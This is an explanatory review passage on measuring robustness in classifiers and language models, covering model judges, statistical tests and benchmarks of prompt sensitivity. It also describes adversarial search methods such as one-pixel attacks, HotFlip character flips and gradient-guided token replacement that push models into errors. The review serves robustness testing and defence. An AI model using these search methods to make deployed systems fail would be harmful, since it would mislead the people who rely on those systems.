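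Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it can also distort comparisons between pairs. At temperature zero, a fall in the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49 may change the answer, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. If the answer is a single token and the tester can read the model's probabilities, it is best to compare those instead of sampling.

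### When a model does the grading

Testers often use a language model to grade long answers, and an inconsistent grader adds flips that the input change didn't cause. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better response in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. At temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, the rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Researchers also dispute how many flips come from programs that match short answers to a key.

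This measure gives a lower figure than the rate at which two runs disagree. If 13.6% of verdicts on a question go against the majority and there are no ties, two randomly chosen verdicts will disagree 23.5% of the time. Not all of the changes are random noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first. The responses were also deliberately close in quality, which made them harder to judge than usual.

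The instability was concentrated in some of the 29 pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs, while on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict. A tester could therefore start with a few trials on every pair and use the remaining trials on those where the verdicts vary. The judges are old models from one company, so these rates may not hold for current graders.

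### Comparing whole distributions of responses

Some outputs have no right answer to flip. A model asked for medical advice may word its reply differently every time, and the tester wants to know whether an edit changes the replies by more than this ordinary variation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, do this by comparing many responses to each input:

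1. Collect *k* responses to the base input and *k* to the edited one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measure the similarity of any two responses by the angle between their embeddings.
3. Gather the similarities between pairs of base responses into a distribution P₀, and those between base and edited responses into a distribution P₁.
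4. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are.

For the last step they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

ω = ½ KL(P₀‖M) + ½ KL(P₁‖M), where M = ½(P₀ + P₁)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all possible values, and it grows as P departs from M. If P₀ and P₁ are identical, ω is zero.

With a limited number of responses, ω will usually be above zero even if the edit had no effect. To find out how large ω gets by chance, the researchers pool the 2*k* responses, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate ω. They repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these random divisions in which ω is at least as large as the original value. The researchers shuffle whole responses because each response contributes to many of the similarities, so the similarities aren't independent.

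In one case study, researchers put a healthcare question to nine models and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a statistically significant effect. Of the other four, the comedian (ω = 0.32) and a reviewer for a machine-learning conference (ω = 0.28) had significant effects, but the child (ω = 0.27) and the "robot from the future" (ω = 0.15) did not.

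Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models were less robust, but their results only partly support this. They expected significant changes for non-medical roles but not for medical ones. Gemma-2-9B did the opposite, changing significantly for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. But Llama-3.1-8B, another of the smaller models, came closer to the expected pattern than GPT-4 did, changing significantly for three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones.

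The test can show that responses changed, but not whether they got better or worse. It also detects only differences that the embedding captures. Two replies that differ by a single digit in a dose might have almost identical embeddings. The researchers found that the p-values and effect sizes depended on the embedding model.

### Many tests and many variants

The case study involved 72 tests, one for each combination of role and model. If no role had any effect, about 5% of the tests, or between three and four, would still be significant at the 5% level. The study found 18 significant results, so most are probably real, but we can't tell which. The chance of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests at level α is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*, which is 87% for 40 tests at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each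 of 40 tests would need a p-value below 0.00125. This makes real effects harder to detect, so Rauba and colleagues suggest collecting more responses.

In the portrait study, Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare every pair of their 19 models, which makes 171 tests. Four of these tests put two models released in July 2026 ahead of the best earlier ones, with p-values between 0.011 and 0.026 that the researchers report as unadjusted. None of the four results would remain significant after a correction for 171 tests, and only one would after a correction for those four alone.

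A related problem arises when a tester tries many edits on each item. Suppose a suite has 1,000 items, each with 40 variants, and every variant has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that an item passes all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so about 33% of items fail at least once. Three summaries of the same results then look very different:

| Summary | Typical value | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
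| Mean failure rate | 1% | Users will send a mixture of variants, and overall performance matters |
| Failure rate of the worst variant | About 1.7% | Some users may always meet the same variant, such as one camera or one dialect |
| Any-failure rate | 33% | An attacker can try every variant, or a single failure is unacceptable |

All 40 variants have the same true failure rate. The worst one appears to fail 1.7% of the time only because the tester picked it after seeing the results, and its measured rate would probably fall back to about 1% in a fresh run.

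The any-failure rate, the share of items that fail on at least one variant, depends on whether the same items keep failing. If each of 40 variants fails on 1% of items, the rate can be anywhere from 1%, if the same items fail every time, to 40%, if no item fails twice. The rate also rises and accumulates noise as variants are added, so testers can't use it to compare suites of different sizes. In the portrait study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8% of its answers between the original examples and an average new set, but 14.8% at least once over all six sets. A fair control for 40 variants would be to re-run the base input 40 times and count the items that fail at least once.

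### Items that share a template

McNemar's test assumes that each pair is an independent piece of evidence, but pairs from one template often succeed or fail together.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs at the start of this section come from 50 templates with 20 pairs each. All 40 flips from right to wrong come from two templates, and the 30 flips from wrong to right come from two others, 20 from one and 10 from the other. A *clustered* standard error accounts for the way pairs from the same template can change together. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the average change in score from each pair's change (−1, 0 or 1), adds up the results within each template, squares each template's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by 1,000. Here the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, more than four times the 0.84 that the tester would get by treating the pairs as independent.

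The correction can be just as large in real data. Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three common tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

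Another method is to resample whole groups. The tester repeatedly draws templates at random, keeping each template's pairs together, and measures how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with questions and their paraphrases. Kim and colleagues did it with 66 faces, each in one real and two AI-made versions, and the limits of their confidence intervals moved by only about a point. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes paired and clustered calculations.

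Repeated answers to one question form a group too, so 100 questions asked ten times each don't count as 1,000 independent questions. In the example with 50 templates, adding more names or places to the same sentences would hardly narrow the confidence interval. To narrow it further, the tester would need to write new templates.

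## Searching for the one change that breaks a model

A tester can search among all edits of some kind for one that makes the model fail on a given input, instead of trying a fixed list of variants. Researchers call this a worst-case search or an adversarial attack. A successful search proves the failure exists, because anyone can check the original and edited inputs. It doesn't show how often users will encounter that failure, because the search may have passed over thousands of harmless edits before finding it.

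### Changing one pixel

Early attacks on image classifiers usually altered many pixels slightly and limited the total size of the change. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the number of pixels instead and let the chosen pixel take any colour. For an image x and a change e(x), their search tries to

maximise f_adv(x + e(x)) subject to ‖e(x)‖₀ ≤ d

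Here f_adv is the probability that the network gives to a chosen wrong class, and ‖e(x)‖₀ is the number of pixels changed. In the one-pixel attack, d is 1.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, so each picture has about 17 billion single-pixel variants, far too many to try. Su and colleagues therefore used *differential evolution*, which gradually improves a population of candidate solutions. Each of their 400 candidates consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. In every round the program made 400 new candidates by combining old ones, usually adding a scaled difference between two of them to a third. A new candidate replaced its predecessor only if it did better. The search ran for at most 100 rounds and needed only the network's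 output probabilities.

The table gives the share of images for which the search found a pixel that changed the network's answer.

| Test images | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, original version | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% | – |
| ImageNet (150 photographs) | – | – | – | 16.0% |

The Kaggle version, from a data-science competition, includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies, and the experiment on it counted pictures that the network already got wrong. Those pictures can't explain the whole gap between the first two rows. AllConv was right on 86.9% of the Kaggle pictures, so even if every picture it got wrong counted as a success, changing one pixel would still have made it misclassify about 64% of the others. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool on the original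 pictures because they were more accurate and more confident there. The follow-up *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the network classified the unchanged picture correctly.

Changing one random pixel at a time to a random colour made AllConv misclassify 49.7% of the Kaggle pictures, compared with 15.6% for VGG16. Harmful pixels were therefore much easier to find by chance in AllConv, although the evolutionary search succeeded almost equally often on both networks. The paper describes the budget for the random search both as 100 tries per picture and as equal to that of the evolutionary search, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the methods comes from the number of tries.

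### Changing one character

A tester who can see inside a network can also use its *gradient*, a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope describes how the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, would change if that number changed slightly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to choose which character of a text to replace.

Their classifier receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing *a* with *b* moves the 1 from one slot to another, so the estimated change in the loss J is

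ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

If the slope for *b* is 0.9 and the slope for *a* is −0.3, the estimated rise is 1.2. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible substitutions. Testing them all would take a separate run of the model for each, while one forward pass and one backward pass give estimates for all of them.

In one example, a classifier assigned a news report about the South African township of Soweto to "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it choose "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence. Such one-character failures were not typical. In the main experiment, the search could combine changes to up to 10% of a text's characters, and it made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong class. When success required only 50% confidence, the search changed an average of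 4.2% of the characters, or about eight in a text of 200.

People classified the edited articles almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%. Replacing whole words was harder because the new word had to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues set strict rules about similarity and grammar, and under those rules one or two replacements made the classifier mislabel only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had originally got right.

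Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured the damage from exactly one edit. They allowed the search to swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It had to leave the first and last letters of a word alone, along with very common words and words of fewer than four letters. They defined robustness as

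R = average over sentences *s* of min 1[C(*s*′) = *y*], with the minimum taken over all *s*′ in A(*s*)

A(*s*) is the set of allowed edits of *s*, C is the classifier and *y* is the right answer. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a sentence counts only if the classifier is right on every allowed edit.

The accuracy of BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when the search edited the reviews. The search tried the allowed edits on each review until one caused a misclassification or none were left, so it found every review that one of those edits could make BERT misclassify. Accuracy fell to 64.1% when the search could only swap letters and to 46.2% when it could only insert them. Human readers judged that 48 of 50 reviews with successful edits had kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

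One edit could therefore break about half of the reviews that BERT had got right, but this doesn't show how often a random typo would break one. A six-letter word has five places for an inserted letter, which allows up to 130 insertions, or 1,300 across ten such words. If only one of those 1,300 causes an error, a random insertion will do so less than 0.1% of the time. If 650 do, the rate is 50%. Both cases lower worst-case accuracy by the same amount, so a tester needs random edits, like those in typo benchmarks, to tell them apart.

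A search also succeeds more often when its edits give the model more distinct inputs. A classifier that reads whole words turns most misspellings of "beautiful" into the same "unknown word" symbol, while one that reads characters receives a different input each time. One edit lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% for the word classifier and from 70.3% to 32.6% for the character classifier. This helps explain why putting a spelling corrector in front of BERT raised its worst-case accuracy to 75.0%, while further training on randomly misspelled reviews lowered it to 41.0%.

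To choose two edits, Pruthi and colleagues kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second. This lowered BERT's accuracy to 24.6%, but searching all pairs might have lowered it further.

### What search adds to random changes

A study needs a random control to separate the effect of choosing an edit from the effect of editing at all. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared chosen edits with random ones on four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, all small language models by current standards. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia and picked a share of the tokens in them at random. At each of these positions, a program used the gradient to list the 50 replacements with the largest estimated effect on the loss, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. The control put a random token at each position the search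 had changed.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. GPT-2 scored 3.92 on the unchanged passages.

| Model | Share of tokens selected | Random replacement | Searched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 3.92 | 4.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 8.61 | 9.80 |

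At a 5% replacement rate, random replacements raised GPT-2's score by 0.89 and replacements found by search raised it by 1.46, so the random ones did about 60% as much damage. At both rates, all six models did worse with searched replacements than with random ones, and the text they then generated also changed more.

The gradient accounts for only part of the search's advantage, because the search could try up to 50 tokens at each position, while the control tried one. In a separate test on GPT-2 at 30%, a search that tried only the gradient's top-ranked token reached 8.91, not far above the random control's 8.52. That comparison is rough, since a search with fewer options may also make fewer changes. A control that kept the most damaging of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient contributes.

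The study doesn't test single changes either, since 5% of a 128-token passage is six tokens and 30% is 38. The search chose the replacements but not their positions, so a search that chose both might do more damage. Neither measure compares outputs with a right answer, so the results show how much the models' behaviour changed, but not how many mistakes they made.

### Why a failed search proves little

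If 10,000 random single-pixel changes all leave a classifier's answer intact, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of such changes would alter it. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 17 billion possible single-pixel changes, and 0.03% of them is about five million.

A search that follows the gradient can miss them too. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but turning a black pixel white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit on the error. Let *m* be the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. If a pixel changes by *v* and the gradient at that pixel is *g*, then

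|Δ*m* − *g*·*v*| ≤ λC/2

C is the number of colour channels, and λ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. When λ is large, the estimate can have the wrong sign. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of changing a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on three others it was negative.

The same paper reports several searches on the same models. The table shows the share of test images that each model classified correctly and for which the search found no change that caused an error. The last column combines the three searches with a second version of the gradient-following search.

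| Model | Pixels allowed | Follows the gradient | Random changes, keeps improvements | Mixed method | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist pixel attacks | 20 | 84.0% | 61.4% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet classifier trained to resist small changes to all pixels | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

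The second model's developers had trained it against a gradient-following search, and it looks far more robust against that search than against random changes. On the third model, the gradient-following search breaks more images than random changes do. A tester who ran only one of the two searches would have overestimated at least one model's robustness by about 17 points or more. Even the combined figures are upper limits on robustness, because another search might break more images.

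Resistance to one kind of change also does not carry over to another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* points out that a network can be vulnerable to small changes across the whole image but not to one-pixel changes, or the reverse.

### Proving that no small change works

*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, base this proof on a vote. They make thousands of copies of an image, keeping a random *k* of its *d* pixels in each copy and blanking out the rest. A network classifies every copy, and the system outputs the class with the most votes.

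Suppose someone changes ρ pixels of the image. A copy that keeps none of those pixels looks exactly as it did before, so its vote cannot change. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently, and their expected share is

Δ = 1 − C(*d* − ρ, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*)

C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pixels from *d*. The change can raise or lower any class's share of the vote by at most Δ, so a class that starts with a share above 0.5 + Δ must still win.

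For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, of which each copy keeps 45, one changed pixel gives Δ = 45/784, or 0.057. Eight changed pixels give 0.378, and nine give 0.414. If the right class has 90% of the vote, it keeps at least 52.2% after any change to eight pixels, so it still wins. With nine changed pixels, the guaranteed share falls to 48.6%, which is too low for a certificate. The calculation assumes that every affected copy switches its vote, so a harmful nine-pixel change may not exist.

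The system estimates the vote from 10,000 random copies. It uses a low estimate of the winning share so that each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. The next table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the voting system, and the number of changed pixels for which the system could certify correct answers on at least half of the test images.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Certified pixels (median) |
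|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 of 1,024 |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 of 50,176 |

The certificate applies only to the voting system, which needs thousands of runs for each image and is less accurate than an ordinary network. Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. With 100 pixels instead of 45, accuracy on the digits rises to 98.8%, but the median certificate falls from eight pixels to four.

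Levine and Feizi also attacked their own system, and the search had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the system misclassify a digit or abstain. For a typical digit, the certificate guarantees safety only up to eight changed pixels, so neither method determines what happens between eight and 31. The proof also doesn't cover blur, which can alter every pixel, and it counts an unchanged answer as correct even if the edit has turned one digit into another.

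Other researchers try to prove that an existing network is robust. A digit with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, too many for a verifier to check one by one. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the smallest lead the right class could have over any other class under all allowed changes. To make this feasible, it replaces the network's curved responses with straight-line limits, which make the worst pixels easy to identify. If the lead stays positive, the image is safe. If not, the verifier divides the possible changes into smaller groups, for example by fixing one of the changed pixels, and tries again. An exact but slow solver handles the groups that remain.

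Better limits make these proofs faster. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) sped up the leading verifier of the time by 1.24 to 7.07 times on its hardest tests. Deng and colleagues then proved 641 of 740 cases safe against any change to five pixels, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier tool they tested. They had first removed the images that a search could break, so these figures don't give the share of all images that are safe.

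Using search and proof together, we can determine for most images whether one change breaks the model. The table shows the results for one small digit classifier that was right on all 100 test images.

| Pixels allowed | Search found a failure | Verifier proved safety | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |

With three pixels, the two methods account for every image. With six, 17 images are in neither column, either because the verifier ran out of time or because it found a failure that the search missed.

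This classifier has only 512 neurons. The largest network in the study has 34,688, and Deng and colleagues tried to prove only ten images safe on it, with three changed pixels. They succeeded for eight, taking an average of 13 minutes each on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

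## Prompts changed without changing their meaning

People who type questions into a model misspell words, paste in stray characters and ask for the same thing in different ways, without trying to make the model fail. To measure how much this ordinary variation matters, researchers apply a fixed list of edits to existing tests and compare the scores, rather than searching for the edit that does the most damage. The edits are meant to be answer-preserving, so a fall in accuracy indicates a weakness in the model, provided that they really do preserve the answer and the scoring program recognises a right answer however the model writes it. Much of the disagreement about how sensitive models are comes from studies in which one of these conditions may not have held.

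### The Brittlebench suite

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, applied 15 operators to eight standard tests. The operators fall into four groups:

- *Word-level edits* add typos, delete common words such as "of", put spaces around punctuation, insert runs of spaces, merge neighbouring words or split words in two.
- *Padding* adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
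- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrasing* uses the language model GPT-4o to replace words, restructure sentences or reword the question freely.

Six of the tests are multiple-choice and cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), maths (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The other two involve writing short programs (HumanEval) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. Three more open-weight models, tested on a reduced version, showed broadly similar weaknesses.

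Applying an operator once can change many words. By default, the typo operator alters each word with a probability of one half, so a 40-word question gets about 20 damaged words. The typo results therefore apply to badly garbled questions, not to questions with a single typo.

The researchers consider an edit harmless if the listed answer is still right and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions from six of the tests, covering the four kinds of edit most likely to do harm (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words). It rejected five, or 0.2%, because the edits damaged critical words or symbols, for example by breaking up "greater than".

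Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of test and operator, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.2%. Because GPT-5 accepted nearly every edit, the experts must have rejected about 6% of them to disagree that often. Unless their sample was unusual, up to 6% of all the edited questions may have lost something essential, which could explain much of a four- or five-point fall in accuracy.

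### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the same question can be right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

variance of *Y* = variance between questions + average variance within a question

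If a model correctly answers a share *p* of a question's versions, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows an invented example with four questions, each in four versions.

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
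| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is 0.094, and the variance between questions is the remaining 0.156. The *brittleness score* is the share of the total variance that comes from within questions, here 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%.

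In the real data, this share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. A share of about half can occur even when few questions have unstable answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions right in half of their versions and the other 90% right every time. Its brittleness score is 53%. A weaker model with the same 10% of unstable questions, but with the rest split evenly between always right and always wrong, scores only 10%. A model's brittleness score can rise just because it gets better at the stable questions.

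Guessing also raises the score, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option each time the wording changes, and this counts as sensitivity to the prompt. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from within questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now know enough to do similarly well on these tests, leaving sensitivity to wording as the main difference between them. But guessing could produce the same pattern on a test as hard as GPQA. The researchers also ran each version only once, so the score includes the noise floor, and they treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

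### What the edits cost

The table gives the fall in average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before editing* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *81.5%* | *43.5%* |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
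| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| Words replaced | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Sentences restructured | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama-3.1-8B with quotation marks at both ends of the text. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same padding lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model probably wasn't just choosing wrong options. The scoring program accepted only an option enclosed in an answer tag, and the most likely explanation is that the padded prompts often led the model to leave out the tag.

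Claude Opus 4.5 lost several points to word-level edits but almost nothing to paraphrasing. GPT-5 lost more to typos and also lost between 4 and 6 points to personas, emotional phrases and paraphrases. These are averages, and the losses varied widely between tests. For the most damaging kind of paraphrase, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.5 for Claude. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results don't show how well it would do if it could reason at length about a damaged question.

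A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure may overstate the disruption, because it counts even a swap between two neighbours, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. When prompts had no worked examples, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for padding with line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so the typical change was larger than one swap. But the study included no re-runs, so it is unclear how often closely matched models would change places without any edit. The 63% also excludes GPT-5 and Claude.

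The largest drops were on the programming test, where word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. These edits probably changed the meaning of the prompts, because each prompt in this test contains the beginning of a program, and a space inside a name changes what a program means. The researchers checked whether the edits preserved meaning on only six of the eight tests.

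### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring programs create much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 templates for each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. They scored most of the tests twice, first with the usual programs and then by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer matched the key.

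Programs that score multiple-choice questions usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the options as the next piece of text, and take the most probable option as its choice, instead of reading a written answer. This can go wrong when a template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". A model that is about to write "I" may give every option a tiny probability, and the most probable option may not be the one it would have named. For free-text answers, a program may count the words the answer shares with the key, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the key is "50 years".

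Gemma-2-9B, one of the open-weight models, shows how much this matters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the program put its accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also says that the judged scores varied by 0.17, but that can't be right, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.)

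The next table shows how closely model rankings agreed across templates. The last column gives the share of questions on which human markers judged one model right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

| Test | Rank correlation, program | Rank correlation, judge | Same result with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
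| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore comes from crude matching rather than from using a program. On GPQA, however, the ranking of four open-weight models changed a good deal even with the judge.

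The last column weakens the claim that sensitivity is mainly an artefact. The human markers assessed 50 questions per test, and on 27% of them the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues take the other 73% as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But if changing the template makes some answers right and others wrong, the changes cancel in the average, so the average can have a small standard deviation even when many answers change. Some of the 27% may be noise, since each question had 12 attempts and there were no re-runs.

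The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly changed different things. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* altered the text around the question, while Brittlebench's typos altered the question itself. Their results on rewording largely agree. In prompts without worked examples, no kind of paraphrase lowered the scores of Claude or any of the six open-weight models by more than 1.2 points on average, though GPT-5 lost more. Padding is closer to a change of template, and the large, erratic losses it caused seem to result from rigid scoring.

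Scoring may also explain some of the damage from typos. In Brittlebench's main results, typos, deleted words and runs of spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. A separate analysis of the same three edits left out every question whose answer the scoring program couldn't extract, and Claude lost only 2.8 points when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. The two analyses may also weight the tests differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of scoring. But Claude lost accuracy even when the program could extract its answers. After allowing for scoring and templates, what remains is a loss of a few points on heavily damaged text and an unknown number of flips that don't show up in averages. Part of that loss may come from questions that became unanswerable.

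Scores from a model judge on open-ended tasks can still be hard to interpret. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had a model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread between versions, which the researchers call a scaling law. The scale's upper limit would produce some of this pattern anyway, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Some versions also introduced ambiguity or unrelated text, so their responses may have deserved lower scores.

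### New names and number formats

Maths problems should be easier to score because the answer is a number. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and edited problems from GSM8K. They replaced the characters' names in 341 pairs and changed the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows how often three small open-weight models got the original right and the edited version wrong.

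| Model | All pairs | New names | New number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are very large effects for such slight edits, and the design leaves some doubt about their cause. The figures leave out flips from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell. The models ran at temperature zero, but the same prompts weren't run again to measure the noise floor. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" might also change how a model writes its answer, say from "$18" to "18 dollars", and a strict grading program could mark one of these wrong.

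Such scoring errors are plausible on GSM8K. Han and colleagues note that recent open-weight models routinely exceed 75% on this test, but in Brittlebench the much larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored only 65% and 54% on the original problems. Adding a persona or something similar to the prompt raised Llama's score to 66%, which is hard to explain if the score measured only its arithmetic.

Han and colleagues also looked for where in each model the edit takes effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. The *logit lens* converts the numbers at any layer into the token that the model would choose if it stopped there. The tokens for the original and edited problems first differed at an earlier layer in pairs that flipped than in pairs that didn't. The average layer was 9.1 for pairs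 that flipped and 11.6 for the others in Mistral, 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen.

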